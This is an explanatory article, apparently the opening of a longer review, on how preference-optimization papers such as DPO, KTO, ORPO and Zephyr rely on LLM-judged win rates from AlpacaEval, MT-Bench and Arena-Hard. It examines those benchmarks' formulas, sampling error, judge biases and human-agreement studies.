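# Preference win rates as the main evidence in preference-optimization research

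## What a win rate is and how the three benchmarks compute it

Preference optimization means training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred, so that the model gives more answers like the preferred one. Researchers have published many such methods since 2023. In most of their papers, the main evidence for a new method is its win rate, which is how often another language model, acting as judge, prefers the new model's answers to a fixed set of comparison answers. Researchers often take a higher win rate to show that a method "improves alignment". Whether this is justified depends on which answers the judge compares and on how many prompts.

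To build a chat model, a developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. The resulting model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adds that tendency by training the network further on example prompts paired with good answers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this step as standard practice across many language-model pipelines.

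Preference optimization usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). After SFT, its researchers trained a reward model to predict which output human labelers would prefer, then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, 2023), the starting point for most of the later methods, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs with a single classification-style loss and no separate reward model. OpenAI had already evaluated the InstructGPT models by how often people preferred their outputs to those of one fixed SFT model, so the win rate is older than the benchmarks that made it routine. In 2023, language models began to replace people as the judges.

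A multiple-choice test can be graded with an answer key, but an open-ended prompt such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression" has no key. Older metrics score an answer by its similarity to a reference text. They struggle with open-ended prompts because it is hard to collect references diverse enough to cover the valid answers, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. Tests with answer keys miss most of what chat training changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) observed that users strongly prefer chat-tuned models to their base models, but that benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic knowledge) cannot effectively tell the two apart.

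That leaves asking people, which is slow and costs money. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 for each model they evaluated on 805 prompts. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, running the current version of the same benchmark with a language model as judge costs under $10 and takes less than three minutes. An academic group that wants to test twenty training configurations therefore has a strong reason to use a language model.

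### The formula

Take N prompts. For each prompt the tested model writes an answer, and the benchmark holds a stored baseline answer that some other model wrote once for everybody. The judge model reads the prompt and both answers and returns a vote f between 0 and 1 in favor of the tested answer. The win rate is the mean vote, as a percentage:

win rate = 100 × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

With yes-or-no votes, f is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. AlpacaEval, for example, gives each output half a vote when the two are identical.

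Some benchmarks use probability-weighted votes instead. The judge assigns a probability to each of the two tokens that could name the better answer, and the benchmark uses the tested answer's probability as the vote. Suppose the judge gives the tested answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2 on four prompts. Counted as yes-or-no votes, these are three wins out of four, a win rate of 75%, but the weighted votes average 56%. A weighted win rate is therefore not quite the share of prompts won, although papers usually describe it that way.

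The formula gives a win rate from 0 to 100. A model compared with itself gets 50, and swapping the two sides turns a win rate of w into 100 − w. A win rate has meaning only relative to a particular baseline and judge. The same models scored much lower on the second version of AlpacaEval, which has a stronger baseline and a new judge, than on the first. GPT-4 went from 95.3% to 23.6%, as listed by Dubois and colleagues, and Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, went from 26.5% to 2.6%.

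(A warning about vocabulary: AlpacaEval's documentation calls the baseline a "reference model". In papers about DPO that phrase has another meaning, the frozen copy of the starting model from which the loss measures departure.)

| | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805, one turn | the same 805 | 80, two turns each | 500, one turn |
| Baseline answers | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo | none | GPT-4-0314 |
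| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge's output | a preference | a probability | a score for each turn | one of five verdicts, in both orders |
| Printed result | win rate | win rate, raw and length-controlled | mean score, 1 to 10 | win rate from a fitted model |

### AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm, a simulator that Dubois and colleagues built so that researchers could compare training methods without hiring crowdworkers. Language models replaced the crowdworkers, both in labeling the training pairs and in judging the results. Dubois and colleagues stated that their goal was to analyze methods and apply the lessons to training on human data, not to produce a good model inside the simulator.

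Their 805 evaluation prompts come from five public sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. The team chose this mixture to resemble what visitors had typed into a public demo of Alpaca, whose prompts it could not release for privacy reasons. To check the mixture, the team compared eleven systems' win rates on it with their win rates on 200 real demo prompts and found a close correlation (r² = 0.97). The team left toxic and unsafe prompts out of the 200, so the check covers only ordinary requests.

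The baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model about as strong as the models the team was training. The judge was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made by varying the underlying model and the prompt. On single comparisons, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a held-out crowdworker. The simulated and human pipelines' rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.98.

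The systems behind the 0.98 rank correlation range from an untuned LLaMA 7B, at 11% in simulation, to GPT-4, at 79%, and almost any judge would order systems that far apart correctly. Systems with closer win rates could switch order. A model with SFT on 10,000 examples had a higher human win rate than one with SFT on 52,000 (44.3% against 40.7%), but a lower simulated one (36.7% against 39.2%). DPO tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation, and the paper gives no human win rate for DPO. A paper that claims a gain of a few points over DPO is comparing systems about this close, so the 0.98 correlation is weak support for its ranking.

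AlpacaFarm also tested replacing the noisy pool with a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people about as well on individual comparisons. When that prompt both labeled the training pairs and judged the outcome, the results were misleading. Optimizing harder against the reward model raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it with human raters, but the decline never appeared with the single prompt. Best-of-1024 sampling (drawing 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward) also looked much better than PPO, a result that strongly disagreed with the human data. AlpacaEval later used a single GPT-4 prompt as its judge, and many later papers train on pairs that GPT-4 rated.

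AlpacaEval is a public benchmark with a leaderboard. Version 1 keeps the 805 prompts in a slightly simplified format, with longer baseline answers from text-davinci-003. GPT-4, at temperature 0, ranks the evaluated model's answer and the baseline answer by preference, and the software shuffles their order. To validate the judge, the team collected four human annotations on each of about 650 prompts. The GPT-4 judge matched the human majority 69.2% of the time, and a single human matched the majority of the others 65.7% of the time.

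GPT-4 has an edge over a single human judge because it is more consistent. People often disagree with one another, while GPT-4 usually gives the same verdict when asked again. But GPT-4's most common verdict still differed from the most common human verdict on 28.4% of the prompts (the team thinks this somewhat overstates the true figure), and adding more prompts does not average out that kind of error. As a baseline, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time. The team also computed a leaderboard correlation with humans, but described it as not very reliable because it covered only nine models.

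AlpacaEval 2 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge, and began weighting votes by probability. Since 2024 its default figure has been a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The maintainers claim that this corrected rate has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

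Tatsu Lab's documentation for AlpacaEval describes it as a quick, cheap proxy for human evaluation of simple instruction-following tasks, useful during model development. The lab advises against relying on it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, because the prompts may not represent advanced use, judges may favor style over factuality, and the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could cause. At the top of its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the lab also cautions that GPT-4 and Claude, as judges, may favor longer outputs and models fine-tuned on the judges' own outputs.

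### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench to test multi-turn conversation and instruction following, with questions hard enough to tell chatbots apart. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, STEM knowledge, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post with every sentence starting with the letter A.

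MT-Bench is most often run with single-answer grading, in which GPT-4 reads one model's answer at a time and scores each turn on a ten-point scale. The result is the average of 160 such scores. Because the answers aren't compared with a baseline or an opponent's answers, this result is a score and not a win rate, although papers routinely print it in the same table as the other two benchmarks' results. A score of 7.3 should not be converted into a win rate, or a win rate of 22.1% into a score. Zheng and colleagues themselves expected single-answer grading to have trouble with subtle differences between two models, and the scores to shift if the judge model changed.

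The paper's larger purpose was to test whether a language model can stand in for human raters. Later work often cites its main finding, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. That figure excludes ties. On the first turn, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of the 58 expert labelers in 85% of cases where both sides named a winner, compared with 81% between two humans. When ties are included, along with cases where GPT-4's verdict changed after the answers swapped places, agreement drops to 66%, compared with 63% between humans. GPT-4 still agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but in about two-thirds of cases rather than five out of six.

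Agreement also depends on how far apart the models are, rising among non-tied votes from about 70% for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. When GPT-4 compared two near-identical answers, it gave the same verdict after their order was swapped only 65% of the time, which is why AlpacaEval randomizes the order and Arena-Hard judges each pair twice. On ten math questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when it could refer to a solution it had already worked out.

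Training runs in the same paper give some idea of what raises an MT-Bench score. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its score from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU accuracy rose from 35.2 to 37.3. The authors interpreted this to mean that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 prefers, without adding much knowledge.

### Arena-Hard

By April 2024, too many models had MT-Bench scores too close to separate, so LMSYS, the group behind both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, introduced Arena-Hard v0.1 in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). The group started with 200,000 queries that users had typed into Chatbot Arena and used software to sort them into more than 4,000 topics. A language model then rated each prompt on how many of seven criteria it met, including specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. LMSYS drew two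 prompts from each of 250 topics with an average score of at least six out of seven. The resulting 500 prompts are mostly technical problems, unlike the everyday requests in AlpacaEval.

The baseline answers come from GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer and then picks one of five verdicts: much better or slightly better for either side, or a tie. It does so in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model, and a decisive loss costs more than a narrow one. LMSYS then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every model i a strength sᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at

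P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

The published "win rate" is this probability against the baseline. Because each model is compared only with the baseline, the best fit gives the model's share of wins, which is still an average of the verdicts, with decisive ones counting extra.

LMSYS judged its own benchmark, Arena-Hard, by two measures. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval 2 with length control 83.2%, and MT-Bench 22.6%. Agreement is the average score over the pairs that Chatbot Arena separates with confidence. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates it with confidence in the same order, −1 if it does so in the reverse order, and 0 otherwise. Agreement was 89.1% for Arena-Hard, 81.2% for AlpacaEval 2 and 26.1% for MT-Bench. MT-Bench still had a rank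 correlation of 91.3% with Chatbot Arena on the same models, so a high rank correlation guarantees little about how well a benchmark orders models that are close in rank.

This comparison favored Arena-Hard, because its prompts come from Chatbot Arena, the site whose rankings served as the standard. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) later reported a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena, using rankings adjusted for the style of the answers. LMSYS had earlier measured a rank correlation of 94.1% with the unadjusted rankings of April 2024.

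The choice of judge changed the win rates a lot. When LMSYS replaced the GPT-4 judge with Claude 3 Opus, the win rate of Yi-34B-Chat, an open model, went from 23.1% to 46.6%, and agreement with Chatbot Arena fell to 66.7%. Without any training, a system prompt asking for as much detail as possible raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate from 23.2% to 29.9% under the GPT-4 judge, and from 28.0% to 40.8% under Claude.

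Arena-Hard now has a second version, v2.0. SourcePulse's summary of the project, *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts for v2.0, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges and an optional control for style. Win rates from v2.0 and v0.1 are not comparable, so readers need to know which version a paper used.

### How large the sampling error is

The prompts in a benchmark are a sample, and another sample would have given another win rate. For yes-or-no votes the standard error, the typical size of that wobble, is

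SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

where p is the win rate as a fraction. At p = 0.5 this gives 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 2.2 points on Arena-Hard's 500. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an AlpacaEval result of 50% is compatible with anything from roughly 46.5% to 53.5%. The tables in AlpacaFarm show the same thing, with most entries carrying a ±1.7.

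Calculating the standard error for MT-Bench requires the spread of the scores. If the average scores of the 80 questions had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is only a plausible guess, the standard error would be 2/√80, or about 0.22 points on the ten-point scale.

Arena-Hard's 1,000 judgments amount to fewer than 1,000 independent samples, because each prompt is judged in two orders and the two results are hardly independent. LMSYS gives models near 50% an interval of about ±2.2 points, which implies a standard error of 1.1 points, half the value from the formula. Ties and graded verdicts may account for part of this difference. If the bootstrap behind the interval resamples single judgments instead of whole prompts, it also counts the same evidence twice. Understated standard errors are common. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, cites earlier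 work in which the correct standard error for repeated samples of the same items was more than three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Probability-weighted votes reduce the standard error of a win rate. Yes-or-no votes vary because the judge is more likely to favor the tested answer on some prompts than on others, and because the vote on each prompt then comes out as either 0 or 1. Using the probability directly removes the second source of variation. Suppose the judge gives 0.8 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest. The mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation of the votes falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the standard error on 805 prompts falls from 1.8 points to 1.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends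 analyzing token probabilities for this reason. Using probabilities makes the win rate more precise but doesn't correct any bias in the judge.

A paper about a new method needs the standard error of the difference between two models' win rates, which the usual presentation does not give. Suppose method A beats the baseline on 52% of prompts and method B on 48%. Treating the two results as independent gives the difference a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 4-point gap is only 1.6 standard errors, which is inconclusive. But A and B answered the same prompts, and some prompts are easy for both to win. If both beat the baseline on 40% of the prompts, neither does on another 40%, A alone wins on 12% and B alone on 8%, only the last 20% of prompts distinguish the methods. Taking the difference prompt by prompt then gives a standard error of 1.6 points, and the same gap is 2.5 standard errors,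 which most people would accept as real.

This is a paired comparison, so it requires the votes on each prompt, or at least their correlation, as well as the two win rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends reporting pairwise differences with their standard errors whenever models are compared. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates the benefit on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. At 50% accuracy the unpaired standard error is 4 points, and pairing the models while averaging over several sampled answers reduces it to 1 or 2. The same paper notes that reducing paired results to one number per model, using a common reference opponent, necessarily loses information. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both do this by design, and neither has the judge compare A's answer directly with B's.

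All of these errors concern a finished model. LMSYS had its judge score the same GPT-3.5 Turbo three times and got 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75, so noise in the judge itself is small. These scores don't measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained the model again. A different random seed or ordering of the data gives a different model with its own win rate. A claim about a method covers all the models it would tend to produce, and a single training run samples only one of them. If runs of the same method varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (again an assumed figure), the difference between two methods with one run each would have a standard error of 2.1 points from that source alone, and adding prompts to the benchmark would not reduce it.

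### Two meanings of "alignment"

In the narrow sense, a model is aligned if people, or a judge standing in for them, prefer its answers. Zheng and colleagues use this sense when they write of "alignment with human preference", and a win rate measures it fairly directly, apart from the judge's errors. In the broad sense, alignment covers properties a user may not notice in a single answer: whether the model tells the truth when a falsehood would be more pleasing, whether it refuses to help with something dangerous, and whether it does what its user intends. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper already used both senses. It defined aligning a model as training it to act in accordance with the user's intention, and its leading chart showed how often labelers preferred the outputs.

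The benchmark builders did not claim to measure alignment in the broad sense. Zheng and colleagues state that their paper "largely neglects safety", that honesty and harmlessness are crucial too, and that even within helpfulness they combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number. Their results include a small example of how the broad and narrow senses can give different results. Alpaca 13B and one version of Vicuna 7B both scored 0.30 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but on MT-Bench Alpaca scored 4.53 and Vicuna 6.04. Someone who saw only the MT-Bench scores would have called the Vicuna model much better aligned, though this is only an illustration because the two models differ in size as well as in training.

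## DPO in 2023: GPT-4 win rates backed by a human study

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, used GPT-4 win rates as the evidence for its main results. It also measured how much reward the method gained for a given amount of change to the model, and checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of human raters. Win rates became standard in later papers, which report the other two measurements less often.

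### The loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as OpenAI practiced it with InstructGPT, has two competing aims. The model should write answers that earn a high reward, and it should stay close to the model it started from, because a model that chases a learned reward too far begins to exploit that reward's errors. The usual objective combines both:

maximize average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

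Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the frozen reference model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers sampled from π. A larger β increases the penalty for moving away.

PPO pursues this objective by trial and error, whereas DPO starts from the fact that it has an exact solution:

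π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to its reward. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, but computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Solving for the reward instead gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena-Hard also uses, makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Fitting this formula to a dataset of preferred answers y_w and rejected answers y_l gives the DPO loss:

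L = −average of log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The first term rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely than the reference model did. The second rewards it for making the rejected answer less likely than the reference model did. Only the gap between the two counts, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster.

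At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the gap between the two log ratios is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to about 0.63 with β = 0.1. The gap would have to grow to about 22 for the recorded preference to reach a probability of 90%. Small changes to each token's probability can add up to a gap that large, because an answer's probability is a product over all of its tokens. With β = 5, a gap of 0.44 would be enough, and the loss would do little to move the model further.

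Each pair also affects the model in proportion to how wrong the model currently is about it, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues report that this weighting matters. Unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without weighting the pairs this way, produced meaningless text on the summarization task.

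*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, through the reference model. This is true of the exact solution, but training evaluates the loss only on answers in the dataset, while the KL divergence depends on the answers the trained model writes. Researchers therefore have to measure how far a DPO model has drifted from the reference model.

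### Reward against distance from the reference model

In the first experiment, models had to continue the opening few words of an IMDb film review so that the review came out positive. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the experiment could measure exactly how well each model did, which is not possible in ordinary chat training.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, on film reviews. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six preference pairs. They then trained the model with DPO, PPO, unlikelihood training and Preferred-FT (supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred continuations). Another baseline, PPO-GT, used the classifier's scores directly as the reward instead of a reward learned from the pairs.

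The sweep included 22 training runs with different settings for how conservative each method should be. For DPO, β ranged from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 steps, the team recorded the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model, and plotted reward against KL.

One method may earn more reward than another because it is better, or only because its settings let it move further from the starting model. A plot like this distinguishes the two cases by comparing methods at the same KL divergence, which a win rate alone does not do. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even PPO-GT, which had access to the true reward.

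This is good evidence about optimization on one narrow task, but weaker evidence about chat. A sentiment classifier is a simple reward, the model had fewer than a billion parameters, and the preference labels contained no human disagreement. PPO's results also depend heavily on its implementation, and the team had to modify the off-the-shelf version to get better results.

### Summaries and dialogue

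The true reward is unknown for real human preferences, so Rafailov and colleagues used win rates for the other two tasks. They used gpt-4-0314 as the judge and randomized the order of the two answers in every comparison. GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence comparison before naming the winner.

The summarization task used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. The training pairs came from an earlier OpenAI project in which people compared summaries. DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The baseline answers were the human-written summaries in the test set.

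The team sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most likely next token, and higher temperatures add randomness. DPO won about 61% of comparisons at temperature 0, where PPO had its best result, 57%. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Preferred-FT did not improve much on the SFT model. As the temperature rose, PPO fell to the level of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO was less affected. The team says it barely tuned β for DPO, so 61% may understate what the method could do.

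They then tested the same models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither had been trained on. DPO won 36% of comparisons against the human-written summaries at temperature 0 and 31% at 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO. DPO's lead grew, although both models now lost most comparisons.

The dialogue task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), about 170,000 conversations that each end in two responses, one of which a person preferred. The evaluation covered only conversations with a single user turn and compared each model's answer with the preferred response from the test set. The starting model was Pythia 2.8B, another open model. The prompt asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful, so the win rate doesn't directly measure harmlessness.

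*Direct Preference Optimization* shows the dialogue win rates in a chart without the values. According to the text, DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's preferred responses, which means a win rate above 50%. It did at least as well as both best-of-128 sampling, which generates 128 answers for each one it returns, and the base Pythia model with two examples in its prompt.

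The comparison with PPO is much weaker here. The team evaluated a publicly available PPO model trained on HH but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia model. They therefore used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, because it optimizes the same learned reward and had performed similarly on summaries. This is a reasonable guess, but it means that only the experiments on summaries and film reviews support the claim that DPO beats PPO.

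### The human study

GPT-4's verdicts depended on the wording of the prompt. Under the "simple" prompt, GPT-4 judged which summary better covered the most important points of the post, and it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The "concise" prompt added the criterion that a summary should leave out unimportant details, and included the sentence "A good summary is both precise and concise."

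To check both prompts, the team recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students or recent graduates with technical backgrounds, and gave each 25 pairs of summaries. One volunteer responded too late for the analysis. The remaining 24 made 600 judgments, and the team discarded the ties, which were about 1% of them.

Each comparison paired a summary from PPO at temperature 0 with one from another system. The other systems were DPO at temperature 0.25, the SFT model at temperature 0.25, and PPO at temperature 1, chosen to cover good, middling and poor summaries. Two people judged each of the 150 comparisons with DPO and the 100 with high-temperature PPO. Only one person judged each of the 125 comparisons with the SFT model, so agreement between humans can't be measured for those.

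| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments, without ties | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, humans | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (simple) and humans | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (concise) and humans | 67% | 79% | 85% |
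| Agreement between humans | 65% | not measured | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which justified the rest of the paper's win rates. But some of that agreement would occur by chance. People gave DPO 58% of the wins, and two raters voting independently at that rate would agree 51% of the time, so their actual agreement of 65% is modestly better than chance. For PPO at temperature 1, agreement was 87%, but 72% would be expected by chance because raters rejected most of those summaries.

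The win rates are more worrying, because the wording of the prompt decided which of the paper's two main methods came out ahead. DPO lost to PPO with the simple prompt, 47% to 53%, but won with the concise prompt, 54% to 46%, and won by more with human raters. Yet GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgments slightly more often when given the simple prompt (70% against 67%). A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still get the overall result wrong if its disagreements mostly favor one side.

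Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones, and they reported both. They were right to use human judgments to choose the prompt, because nobody could otherwise have known which of the two to trust. But the concise prompt gave the SFT model a win rate of 32%, 11 points below the human figure of 43%, so even the better prompt would have exaggerated the gain from preference training.

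The human result for DPO is a little fragile. Most comparisons had two raters, who tended to agree, so the 272 judgments carry less information than 272 independent ones. Allowing for that, the standard error is about 3.3 points, and DPO's 58% win rate is 2.4 standard errors above an even split. The raters probably did prefer DPO's outputs, but the result comes from one training run of each method.

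The third column of the table compares a model with itself at two sampling temperatures. The human win rate was 17%, rather than the 50% expected if temperature made no difference. A comparison of two methods at a single temperature may therefore mostly measure which method suits that temperature.

The study supports using gpt-4-0314, with the concise prompt, as a stand-in for people who compare short summaries of Reddit posts. However, it tested pairs of model-written summaries, while the headline win rates compare a model's summary with a human's. It included no dialogue, so GPT-4's judgments of the HH responses were not checked against human judgments.

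The human study is even weaker evidence about the benchmarks that followed. A rater can read a Reddit post and two short summaries and see what the summaries leave out, but chat prompts range from recipes to code, and the judge may have to know whether an answer is correct. A different judge, or a later version of GPT-4, needs its own check, since changing one clause of the prompt moved the result by 7 points. None of the systems in the study had trained on GPT-4's ratings, so the study also could not reveal the misleading results that Dubois and colleagues got in AlpacaFarm when the same GPT-4 prompt labeled the training pairs and judged the outcome.

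### What KTO and ORPO kept

The papers introducing two well-known DPO variants in early 2024 include only part of this evidence. Neither plots reward against KL divergence. One also omits the human check, while the other includes it for general chat, which DPO's human study did not cover.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss that needs no pairs. Each answer is labeled desirable or undesirable, and the loss compares its log ratio with an estimate of the model's average drift from the reference model. Their main experiments closely follow the DPO paper's design. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the SFT target answer on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. They tested seven models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters and corrected their significance tests for multiple comparisons. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did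 better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters.

For the human evaluation, Ethayarajh and colleagues sampled 256 prompts from OpenAssistant, a set of multi-turn conversations, and discarded those that needed specialist knowledge such as coding. This left 214 comparisons for each method. Workers at an annotation company preferred KTO's answer to the SFT target 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, a difference that was not significant, so GPT-4 understated KTO's advantage relative to the human judges. Individual human judgments matched GPT-4's in 68.7% of cases for KTO and 65.9% for DPO, close to the 67% in the DPO study, but the KTO paper does not report how often humans agreed with each other.

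The KTO paper has no reward curve, even though its loss already requires an estimate of the KL divergence. It reports tests with answer keys, and one of its ablations shows why they are useful. The ablation replaced the curved function in KTO's loss with a straight line and trained a model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with ratings by GPT-4. The model won 10.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.8% for DPO. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 6.1%, compared with 44.1% for DPO and 46.3% for the SFT model. Part of this drop may come from answers in the wrong format, but a badly damaged model would still have ranked above DPO on win rate alone.

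*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) is closer to the pattern that later became common. It combines SFT and preference optimization in one loss, which adds λ times a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer. The penalty shrinks as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. ORPO uses no reference model, which saves memory but also means that training never computes the distance from one. The KL divergence from the starting model could still be measured, but the paper doesn't report it.

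ORPO's main results come from chat benchmarks. Its best model, trained from Mistral 7B on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, had a win rate of 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 10.99% for Zephyr β, a DPO model that others had trained from the same base model on a different data mix. The listed standard errors are just under one point each, so if the two results are treated as independent, the gap is smaller than its own standard error. When ORPO was trained on the uncleaned data, its lead shrank to 0.34 points.

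Hong and colleagues also compared ORPO directly with DPO. On Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.35% and DPO's was 0.78%. On Llama 2 7B, the DPO model's outputs were so poor that the team could not evaluate them, and they took this as support for ORPO. A failed baseline is weak evidence, however, and the learning rate may have caused the failure. The team trained DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the DPO default that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for a model of about that size.

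For smaller models, the judge was a reward model that the team had trained on the same preference dataset as the systems it judged. ORPO's win rate against DPO on HH rose from 41.7% at 125 million parameters to 70.9% at 1.3 billion. The paper also plots how each method shifts the distribution of rewards. These plots are its closest equivalent to the DPO paper's reward curve, but they use a learned reward. They also lack a KL axis, so a reader cannot tell whether ORPO gained more reward for the same change or changed the model more. No human raters took part in the evaluation.

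Ethayarajh and colleagues used ORPO to train Zephyr's SFT model on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The resulting model had a win rate of 5.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.8% for DPO and 6.4% for the SFT model. This doesn't contradict the ORPO paper's result, because the starting model, training length and judge's prompt were all different, but it does show that a method's win rate means little without the setup that produced it.

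The abstract of Hong and colleagues' first version reported results on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and IFEval, a test in which software checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. The abstract of the version they published at the EMNLP conference later in 2024 kept only the AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench results, which were judged by GPT-4.

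## Zephyr: chat benchmark scores presented as "intent alignment"

In October 2023, five months after the DPO paper, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face released a small chat model called Zephyr-7B. In *Zephyr* (2023), they credited DPO with "significantly improved intent alignment". Their evidence was the model's scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, both based on GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 had also rated the answers used for training. The paper has no human study like the one the DPO paper used to support its GPT-4 win rates.

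The model was still influential. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, Nathan Lambert, one of Zephyr's co-authors, credits it and Tülu 2, which reused Zephyr's recipe, with setting off a surge of post-training research. By early 2024 it was a model that new methods were expected to beat, and Hong and colleagues named it in their abstract as one that ORPO surpassed.

### The recipe

Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best base model of its size, and used larger models instead of human writers and raters. They call this distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher".

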